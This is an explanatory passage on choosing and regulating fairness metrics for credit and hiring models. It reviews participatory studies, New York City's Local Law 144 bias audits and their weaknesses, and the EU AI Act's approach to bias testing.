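In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) tested a four-part process: explain the metrics, ask people what they prefer, review the metrics as a group and negotiate a choice. They recruited 18 people with no background in AI and showed them a model that rates applicants in the German Credit data as good or bad risks.

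Each person first spent an hour with a researcher and an interactive display that described eight metrics in plain language and showed each group's results as bars. Participants could then open a view that showed every applicant as a small picture, sorted into coloured blocks for the parts of the formula. They could also move a slider to set the largest acceptable gap and watch each metric turn green or red. At the end, they ranked their three favourite metrics and explained their choices.

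All eight appear in the decision trees, though two have new names. Conditional statistical parity compares selection rates among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as employment. Consistency measures whether similar individuals get the same prediction.

Participants could apply the group metrics to one characteristic, such as age, or to subgroups that combine several, such as young women. Nine of the 18 put an individual metric first (consistency or counterfactual fairness). Seven preferred a group metric applied to subgroups, and two preferred one applied to a single characteristic. Nobody put demographic parity first, and only one person chose equal opportunity, the lender's metric. Some participants disliked equal opportunity because it covers only people with good credit.

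Conditional statistical parity was the most common first choice, with seven votes. Supporters thought it fairer to compare people with similar jobs or savings. One participant objected that age affects employment and credit history, so comparing only similar people could hide a disadvantage. The loan model shows that this disadvantage can be large. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B have steady jobs, and the lender approves 70% of applicants with steady jobs and 20% of the rest, regardless of group. It approves 600 people in group A and 300 in group B, so the impact ratio is 0.5 even though the model satisfies conditional statistical parity exactly.

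For the negotiation, Luo and colleagues formed three teams of six and put people with similar preferences in different teams, so that each team would have differences to negotiate. One person did not turn up. The researchers stayed out of the discussion but asked for a result that everyone could accept.

| Team | How it negotiated | What it agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority votes, until it split three to three | Conditional statistical parity for subgroups, then counterfactual fairness if someone complains |
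| 2 | Everyone defended their own choices and nobody moved; a vote failed because the team insisted on unanimity | Conditional statistical parity for subgroups, then counterfactual fairness and consistency for individuals |
| 3 | A debate dominated by two people | Counterfactual fairness, then conditional statistical parity for subgroups based on at least age and gender |

All three teams reached agreement by combining metrics. This is partly because the rules required everyone's consent, which gave each team a strong reason to include every member's preferred metric. Combining metrics also leaves some of the disagreement for the developer to resolve, who has to decide what to do when a model meets one condition and fails the other. The first team also proposed a useful procedure that none of the decision trees contains. It starts with a routine check on groups, followed by a second look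 at the case of any individual who complains, which amounts to a right of appeal.

A points system would have avoided negotiation, but the result would have depended on the scoring. Counterfactual fairness had six first choices and consistency had five, but with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, consistency scores 23 and counterfactual fairness 21. Conditional statistical parity wins with 36, although 11 of the 18 participants had put another metric first.

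### A different metric for each characteristic

Participants in *EARN Fairness* had to choose from a fixed set of protected characteristics. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) let 30 people without AI expertise decide which characteristics mattered, also using the German Credit data. Over nearly two hours, each participant chose and ranked the features on which the model should be fair, paired every feature with a metric, and set the most unfairness they would accept. They could invent a metric if none of the eight offered suited them.

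The analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants. The researchers excluded the other four because they did not assess the model's outcomes and instead wanted to discuss which information a bank should use to judge whether someone can afford a loan. Excluding them made the results easier to compare, but a lender holding a real consultation could hardly ignore people who thought it was asking the wrong question.

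Participants chose an average of six of the 20 features in the data. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most popular, with 21 people each, followed by age with 20. Fifteen people chose the feature showing whether the applicant had given a telephone number, and many of them considered it irrelevant to creditworthiness. The size of the loan was the only feature nobody chose.

The participants produced 128 pairs of a feature and a metric.

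| Metric | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| A metric of the participant's own | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
| Consistency | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Two other metrics account for the remaining three pairs. Most of the metrics that participants created themselves combined existing ones, as the teams in *EARN Fairness* did. Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features, whereas developers often apply one metric to every protected group. For example, the lender checks equal opportunity between groups A and B and would probably reuse that metric for age without asking whether the same concern applied.

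Participants set strict thresholds, averaging 6% for counterfactual fairness on age and 3.2% for equalized odds on foreign-worker status, although thresholds for metrics they made themselves ranged from 0.5% to 40%. Luo and colleagues contrast these figures with the 10% or 20% that developers commonly allow. The comparison is rough because the percentages measure different things. A 6% threshold for counterfactual fairness limits the share of applicants whose result changes when their age does, while the 20% comes from the four-fifths rule, which uses a ratio rather than a percentage-point gap.

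As with the lender's tolerance, a strict threshold requires a large test set. If the study's 200 test applicants were split evenly into two groups with approval rates of about 80%, the standard error of the gap would be 5.7 percentage points, so a model with no true gap would often miss a 3-point target.

### Differences between countries

Small studies in one city cannot show whether people elsewhere would choose the same metrics. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States. Respondents read explanations of four metrics, then chose the one they thought best for hiring, for an employee award, and for a student art prize where some students had artists as parents.

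Country influenced the choice of metric more than any other characteristic the survey recorded. Chinese respondents most often chose equalized odds, while Japanese and American respondents most often chose equal opportunity. French respondents preferred selecting equal numbers from each group, regardless of group size. Gender and religion made little difference. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that affirmative action in France may explain the French preference, but the survey did not test this. The type of decision mattered less than they had expected, and 30% to 40% of people in each country chose the same metric for all three decisions.

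These results come from only 1,533 of the 4,000 respondents, including 241 in France, because the researchers excluded anyone who answered fewer than four of eight comprehension questions correctly. Even this threshold was low. If every question had four options, someone guessing at random would pass about 11% of the time. The researchers suggest that French respondents may have favoured equal numbers because it was the easiest metric to understand.

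The questionnaire may also have contained a mistake. In the English version that Sasaki and colleagues print, the description of "Equal Ratio", their name for demographic parity, repeats the description of "Equal Number" almost word for word. If respondents saw that text, some were choosing between two metrics with the same definition. The survey is reasonable evidence that a multinational lender should not assume one country's preferences hold in another, but weak evidence about which metric each country prefers.

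### Objections to consultation

Groups of 18 or 26 people can reveal reasons that a developer had not considered, but they can't show how common those reasons are. In *EARN Fairness*, seven of the 18 participants voted for conditional statistical parity. Even in a random sample, that result would be consistent with anything from about 20% to 61% support in the population, and this sample was not random because the researchers recruited through public and university social media. Recruitment for *I think this is fair* was similar, and 29 of the 30 recruits had a degree. A lender would particularly want to hear from people whom banks often refuse, but neither study sought them out.

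People's answers also depend on how the metric is explained to them. *I think this is fair* defined counterfactual fairness as getting the same decision when one feature, such as age, changes and everything else about the applicant stays the same. A model that never uses age passes this test, even if it penalises something closely linked to age, such as a short time in the current job. The definition in the Aequitas tree would also count age's effects on other features. People who chose the metric because they wanted age to make no difference may not have realised that the simpler definition ignores these indirect effects.

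Other studies have found quite different preferences. Sasaki and colleagues cite a survey of 100 people in which demographic parity was the most popular fairness metric for crime and skin cancer predictions, yet nobody in either credit study put it first. The type of decision and the way the researchers asked may together explain the difference.

Alternatively, the lender could leave out the metrics and ask applicants to choose between outcomes, showing them how many people would be approved, would be wrongly refused or would default under each option. This is easier to follow than the metrics, which eight of the 18 participants in *EARN Fairness* found mentally demanding. Luo and colleagues object that a researcher then has to infer which metric people want and may get it wrong. The lender could reasonably do both, starting with the outcomes and then checking whether people still agree with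 their choice when they see the rule behind it.

Better explanations would not remove the disagreement. In the second team, people listened to one another's reasons and nobody changed their mind. A majority vote would settle the choice, but Luo and colleagues point out that the most popular metric offers no protection if society is biased. If group B is a minority, its members could lose every vote on a metric meant to protect them.

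Defenders of consultation can reply that a choice does not need everyone's agreement to be legitimate. People accept court rulings and election results they dislike if they think the process was fair. Raji and colleagues make a similar argument about audits, drawing on procedural justice, the idea that an outcome gains legitimacy from a fair and thorough process. They cite tax surveys in which companies were more willing to accept an audit and pay what they owed if the auditors followed an established method. This evidence about companies may not apply to a person who has just been denied a mortgage.

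The reply is sound only if consultation can change the decision. Madaio and colleagues describe how a researcher working on a predictive policing system might consult the police who will use it but not the residents of the neighbourhoods they patrol. Even practitioners who had consulted affected communities were unsure how much weight to give those communities' views against those of paying customers. The lender could make a stronger case that its process was fair if it consulted people in both groups before approving the metric and published the objections it rejected, with its reasons. The head of mortgage lending would still make the decision, but someone in group B who thought equal opportunity was the wrong test could see who had overruled that view and why, and could raise it again at the annual review.

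## A metric fixed by law: New York City's hiring audits

The lender could consult its customers and still choose whichever fairness metric it preferred. Employers that screen job applicants with software in New York City do not have that choice, because Local Law 144 requires them to publish impact ratios by sex and race every year. The city adopted the law in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers have since studied the published audits, the auditors and the many employers that published nothing, so there is unusually good evidence on what happens when the metric is set by law.

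### What an employer has to do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to assess applicants, if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law covers screening at any stage of hiring or promotion. It does not cover searching a database for people who have not applied.

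Under the department's rule, a tool substantially assists a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same scoring tool. The first weights the score at 40% and an interview and work experience at 30% each, so the law applies. The second weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule the others, so it can conclude that the law does not apply.

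An employer that is covered must have an independent auditor examine the tool each year. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company, but does not need the city's approval. If the tool selects or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor follows four steps, which Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* sets out:

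1. Find the median score of everyone in the sample.
2. Calculate each group's scoring rate, meaning the share of its members who score above that median.
3. Divide each scoring rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio.
4. Count the people left out because their sex or race is unknown.

The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer then posts a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the figures for each group and the number of people in unknown categories. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool.

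The law sets no minimum impact ratio. DCWP states that employers need not take any specific action because of an audit's results, though other discrimination laws still apply and a different city agency handles complaints under them. An employer can therefore publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and still comply with Local Law 144, but using a tool without an audit violates the law even if the tool is even-handed. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 a day for each violation. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not define whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting, so employers can't easily work out what breaking the law would cost.

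### A cut-off that employers may not use

Impact ratios are a defensible choice for hiring because employers rarely know how well the people they rejected would have done the job. But when a tool only scores applicants, the employer decides whom to reject by setting a cut-off, which may be far from the median score. In this invented example, 100 people from each of two groups apply, and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores.

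| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Among the top 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The published audit would show perfect equality, even though three times as many people from group A get an interview. The mismatch can also make a tool look worse than it is in use. If 60 people in group A and 40 in group B score above the median, the published ratio is 0.67. An employer that rejects only the bottom 10% might turn away 8 people from group A and 12 from group B, for a ratio of 0.96.

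Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median unrealistic for this reason. They recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores, using metrics that reflect how employers apply the tool. One auditor told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, that the department had switched the threshold from the average to the median while companies were preparing for the law, which caused delays and extra work.

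For some tools, being selected counts against the applicant. Gerchick and colleagues found audits of two such tools from HackerRank, including a plagiarism detector. If such a detector flags 10% of group A and 5% of group B, the formula gives group B an impact ratio of 0.5, as though group B were worse off.

The formula also compares every group with whichever group has the highest selection rate, which the auditor learns only from the results. One auditor complained to Groves and colleagues that this undermines the statistics, because analysts traditionally choose the protected group before looking at the data. A small group can have the highest rate by chance. In a sample of 1,000 applicants, a group of 20 is just large enough that the auditor has to include it. If a tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection, it will select at least 13 of those 20 in about 13% of audits. The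 small group's rate is then at least 65%, so any group selected at 50% has an impact ratio of 0.77 or less.

### What the published audits report

The city keeps no central collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching employers', vendors' and auditors' websites. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of position. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

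Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues' sample looks much better, with 96% of its 386 ratios above 0.8, but the two results are compatible. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 70% of reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one low figure. An employer can therefore truthfully say that nearly all its ratios pass, even though most audits contain a warning sign.

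All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest had no clear pattern, as one would expect if chance and small groups produced some of them, but real differences between tools could produce the same lack of pattern.

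Auditors did not apply the formula consistently. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the denominator is the highest rate, yet 54% of audits reported at least one ratio above 1. One auditor appears to have chosen the comparison group only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data, then reported ratios for smaller groups that had higher rates. Readers comparing two reports therefore have to check which rate each auditor used as the denominator.

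About three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the department allows when an employer has too few records. Because the department sets no requirements for test data, some auditors used scores from a random-number generator, and one set of test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Random scores give ratios close to 1 in a large sample, regardless of how the tool treats real people.

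Some companies made broad claims on this basis. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". Gerchick and colleagues could find neither the number of applicants in each group nor any mention of missing data in the public version of that audit. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

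### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Race or sex was missing for at least some applicants in 83% of the audits. In several, people with missing information far outnumbered everyone else. The department forbids auditors to infer someone's race or sex, for example from a name, so they report how many people they left out and calculate the ratios for the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much those people could change the results. If x people are of unknown race, a group's true selection rate must lie between two bounds:

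selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Here "selected" and "applied" count the people known to belong to the group. Both bounds assume that everyone of unknown race also belongs to it. The lower bound assumes they were all rejected, and the upper bound assumes they were all selected. Dividing each bound by the highest group's rate gives the range for the impact ratio.

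Suppose an employer selects 150 of 300 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, and another 40 applicants do not state their race. The published impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. If the white selection rate stays at 50%, the range of possible ratios depends on how many of the 40 could be Black.

| Assumption | Black selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 could be Black | 45/140 to 85/140, or 32% to 61% | 0.64 to 1.21 |
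| A quarter are Black, as among known applicants | 45/110 to 55/110, or 41% to 50% | 0.82 to 1.00 |

When Gerchick and colleagues applied the first assumption to the published audits, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that people of unknown race or sex were distributed like everyone else, the figure dropped to 28%. Neither percentage estimates how many tools break the four-fifths rule. The first assumption can't be true of every group at once, and it greatly changes the ratios for groups with few known members. The second is milder but also doubtful, since people who decline to state their race may differ from those who answer. After reviewing research on demographic data, Gerchick and colleagues concluded that it was unlikely to hold.

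Employers already know how many people of unknown race the tool selected, and they could use that number to narrow the range. If the tool selected 20 of the 40, the worst case is that only the 20 rejected people were Black. The Black selection rate would then be 45/120, or 37.5%, and the impact ratio would be 0.75 instead of 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish both the selection rate for people of unknown race and the bounds, neither of which the law requires.

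### Results pooled across jobs and employers

An auditor can also combine data from several employers that use the same tool. The employers do not need to have hired for the same type of job. Under the department's guidance, an employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. A first-time user can therefore publish an audit that includes no data on its own applicants.

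Readers often cannot tell when this has happened. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share some results. Pooling may explain the overlap, but the reports did not make this clear. In 62% of all the audits, the researchers could not identify which job the employer used the tool for.

Pooling can hide disparities when they run in opposite directions. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for each of two jobs.

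| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 60 | 40 | 0.67, for group B |
| Second job | 20 | 40 | 0.5, for group A |
| Both jobs | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | None; both are 1.0 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, but the pooled figures show perfect equality. Favouring group B for the second job does not help someone from group B who wanted the first.

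Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found that pooling had hidden disparities on a large scale. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022, before New York enforced its law. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk tolerance and processing speed. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who played like the employees.

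When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions, every racial group they studied passed the four-fifths rule. They then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only when the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| | Selection rate, all positions | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact |
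|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. Pooling positions by occupation was not much better than pooling them all, because the combined figures revealed a problem in only one occupational group, architecture and engineering.

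These disparities arose even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it and the games do not ask about race. They do not prove that any employer broke the law, because an employer may be able to justify a test that has an adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and a vendor that screens résumés might produce different results. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they missed some adverse impact.

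They recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position, and note that the department's own worked example appears to merge data from different jobs and employers. The main objection is that many jobs attract too few applicants for a reliable test. Even in this large dataset, only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. An auditor could reasonably publish a pooled ratio for the jobs with too few applicants and separate ratios for the rest, with the number of applicants beside each.

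Testing every position would still not show what happens to one person who applies for several jobs. Among people who applied for ten positions that used pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. An impact ratio compares groups within one set of results, so it could equal 1.0 for every job even if the same people were rejected each time.

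Hiring also involves people and earlier decisions that an audit of one tool may not cover. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona where women made up 51.5% of registered job seekers and 49.8% of those hired, which was not a significant difference. But a stage-by-stage audit found five disparities, including an impact ratio of 0.786 in shortlisting for jobs with mid-range salaries. The paper argues that an audit under Local Law 144 would have missed these problems. That claim is probably too strong for the shortlisting result, since the law covers screening tools at any stage, but an auditor who pooled all salaries could easily have missed this disparity.

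### Why a missing audit proves little

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices about hiring software from 13, or 3%. These figures look like evidence of widespread lawbreaking, but Wright and colleagues identify seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

- The employer does not use a hiring tool of this kind.
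- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law does not cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the results.
- It has completed an audit but kept it private to reduce its legal risk.
- It sends notices by post or email.
- It has put the documents somewhere that is hard to find.

They call this situation "null compliance". An outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but usually not that it hasn't, because only the employer knows how much weight it gives the tool. The 18 reports would mean that 90% of employers using covered tools had published an audit if 20 of the 391 employers used such tools, but 9% if 200 did. Employers that decide they are exempt do not have to publish their reasons.

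Employers also have a reason to keep poor results private. A low impact ratio on a company's website could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination claim, and Wright and colleagues note that no federal agency has offered protection to employers that publish. Published audits may therefore show fewer disparities than unpublished ones, and a rise in published ratios over time would be weak evidence that hiring had become fairer.

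Groves and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with auditors and other experts and examined public comments on the draft rule. The interviewees mostly supported the law's aims but thought it worked poorly. Civil society groups had asked the city to drop the condition that a tool must "substantially assist" a decision, because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep the condition, and the city kept it. Groves and colleagues conclude that lobbying narrowed the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt.

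Even willing employers had trouble providing the data. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records and may not want to share them. One interviewee said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", because the department gives so little guidance on sampling. Some auditors inferred race and sex from names despite the ban. One client with no gender data assumed that half of its applicants were women, since women make up about half of the US population, but that assumption does not show how many women the tool selected.

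Some clients did improve their practices. One interviewee said the process had led companies to start thinking about responsible AI and left each with a single document about its system, which gave staff a shared language for discussing it. This is some evidence that a compulsory audit can prompt wider discussion inside a company, though it comes from people who sell the audits and related advice.

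### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the review's conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the findings in more detail. They write for DCI Consulting, which carries out these bias audits and would probably get more business if the city enforced the law strictly.

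According to Timko and Schmidt, the department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found very little non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. Because these companies had all published audits, the comparison does not show how many others used a covered tool without one.

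The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, to report imaginary violations. Most of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The shortage of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers comply. Applicants also have trouble knowing when to complain, because they can't see how an employer weighs a score.

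Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's office concluded that the department could but rarely did. The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year. It refused to research why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

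Annual monitoring would address a known gap. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Some of the newer reports used data from the same period as the old ones. Employers and auditors also tended to replace an old report at the same web address, so applicants could not see whether the ratios had changed.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the department will enforce more aggressively under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission. The department also has more money and staff than before. The prediction covers the department's work in general, so it is only indirect evidence about hiring audits. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a city study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees.

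### Is a fixed metric worth keeping?

The best argument for a fixed metric is that employers cannot pick whichever one makes them look best. The lender in the loan example could publish its equal opportunity difference of 0.00 and leave out its impact ratio of 0.5, but an employer covered by Local Law 144 has to publish its impact ratio. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits into one dataset because the auditors had all been asked for the same figures. Under laws such as the EU's AI Act, which leave the choice of metric to the developer, two companies might publish figures that can't be compared.

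Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that a standard metric was important, but one stressed that it also had to suit its purpose. The New York rule standardises the calculation but little of what goes into it. Two employers can both report a ratio of 0.9, which would look comparable to readers even if one figure came from thousands of applicants for a single job and the other from a mixture of jobs at other companies.

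A fixed metric can also become a target. Although the law sets no pass mark, most of the auditors interviewed called the four-fifths rule a flawed benchmark that their clients expected them to address. A vendor could adjust its scores until the same share of each group scored above the median, yet leave the top of the ranking as unequal as before. Withdrawing the federal four-fifths rule would not solve this, because auditors would still have to calculate the ratio under the city's rule. Applicants would also lose the only widely known guide to what counts as a low ratio.

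These problems are more a reason to add to the required figures than to abandon them. Gerchick and colleagues suggest a public register of audits, a standard file format and a legal duty to keep old reports available. They also propose that auditors attach datasheets or model cards describing the audit data and the employer's cut-offs. Readers could then interpret the required figures and see whose applications the auditor had counted.

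The city could go further and require each employer to publish a second ratio, calculated for its own applicants at the cut-off it uses, and to explain why it chose that cut-off. Small employers would have to report wide margins of error or combine several years of data. But the employer that interviewed 15 people from group A and five from group B would have to publish the ratio of 0.33 alongside the 1.0.

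## Laws and standards that leave the metric to the developer

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. If the lender operated in the EU, the Act would require it to look for bias in its loan model and document its tests. Unlike New York City's hiring law, the Act would let the lender choose the fairness metric. A draft European standard would also require the lender to justify its choice.

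### What the AI Act requires

The duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, credit, education and welfare. The Act distinguishes a provider, which develops a system, from a deployer, which uses it, but a lender that builds and uses its own loan model is both.

| Part of the Act | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Providers | Examine the data for bias and reduce it |
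| Article 11 and Annex IV | Providers | Keep technical documentation, including test methods and results |
| Article 27 | Some deployers | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system |

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm people's health or safety, damage their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take "appropriate measures" against any they find. They must also formulate their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Under this rule, the developers of the US hospital algorithm would have had to state that spending represented need for care, which would have given someone a chance to object.

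The technical documentation must include a fairness metric, but the provider can choose which one. The European Commission's *Annex 4* page lists the required contents, which include the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts" and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The annex also requires an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate for the system. But accuracy is a performance metric too, so a provider could explain its choice of accuracy measure and give no reason for its fairness metric.

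Article 27 applies to fewer organisations. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, it covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance. The lender would have to carry out an assessment, but an ordinary private employer that screens CVs would not. In the assessment, the deployer describes how it will use the system, which groups the system could affect, how they could be harmed and what the deployer will do if they are. This information would help the deployer choose a metric, but Article 27 does not require it to choose one. The Commission is collecting comments on a draft questionnaire for these assessments, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

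Researchers have criticised the EU AI Act for not specifying fairness metrics. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) calls the Act's treatment of fairness ambiguous and warns that, without clearer guidance, AI systems may perpetuate existing biases. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), which proposes a "data bias profile" for datasets, says it is an open question what evidence would show that a provider had done enough to find and correct bias. Part of the difficulty is that the Act combines traditional non-discrimination law with fairness concepts from machine learning, as *It’s complicated* (2025) points out.

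Letting developers choose the metric also causes problems when several companies build parts of one system. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes a hiring system in which one vendor's CV reader ignores protected characteristics, another vendor's ranking tool aims for demographic parity, and the employer sets a cut-off that satisfies the four-fifths rule. The whole system can discriminate even if each part looks compliant. This can happen even when everyone uses the same metric. If two successive stages each have an impact ratio of 0.85 for group B, both pass the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which fails. The paper recommends that vendors disclose their fairness definitions when they sign a contract and that someone audit the complete system. The AI Act helps providers somewhat, because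 it requires component suppliers to agree in writing to share the information providers need to comply.

### Start dates and sensitive data

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

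Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A lender that launched its model in November 2027 and made no significant changes to its design could therefore avoid the duties indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

One part of the amendment already applies and makes fairness metrics easier to calculate. Providers need sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, to compare the groups concerned, but EU data protection law restricts its use. The new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Deployers and providers of other systems may do so too, under similar conditions. They must record why they needed the data and delete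 it once they have corrected the bias. The deletion rule protects applicants but makes repeated testing harder, because a lender that reviewed its metric every year might have to collect the data again each time.

### The draft standard on bias

Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies do not have to follow them, but once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that conforms to it meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. Standards can therefore influence what companies do almost as much as the law does.

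The standard on bias has the provisional number prEN 18283. The project began in November 2024, and the draft opened for public comment in October 2026. Readers can order the draft through the German standards institute's entry for it, DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to a national standards body. The drafting committee must then resolve the comments and put a final version through validation.

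The draft therefore has no legal effect yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

The steps below come from Napolitano's (2026) summary of the draft in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, not from the draft itself. The final standard may differ.

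1. The provider identifies the groups at risk, starting with the characteristics listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.
2. It chooses a metric for each risk and justifies the choice.
3. It fixes a tolerance for each metric before testing.
4. It tests the data and the system's output, which is mandatory. Testing real-world outcomes is only recommended.
5. It records all of this in a bias profile, which becomes part of the technical documentation.

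The Charter's list of protected characteristics is longer than a US lender might expect. It includes language, birth and property as well as race, sex, age and disability. A lender that considers savings will treat poorer applicants differently, so it would need to justify the difference.

The second step could lead the lender to use more than one metric. This is part of an invented bias profile:

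| Risk | Group | Metric and reason | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses creditworthy people | Ethnic minorities | Equal opportunity, because a wrongful refusal can cost someone a home | 5 points |
| Borrowers get loans they can't repay | Young applicants | Predictive parity, because it shows whether young borrowers default more often | 4 points |
| Staff record late payments unevenly | Ethnic minorities | Share of late payments recorded as defaults, because the other metrics depend on these records | 2 points |

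This profile is better than the lender's earlier record, which used equal opportunity for everything. Most participants in *I think this is fair* varied their metrics similarly.

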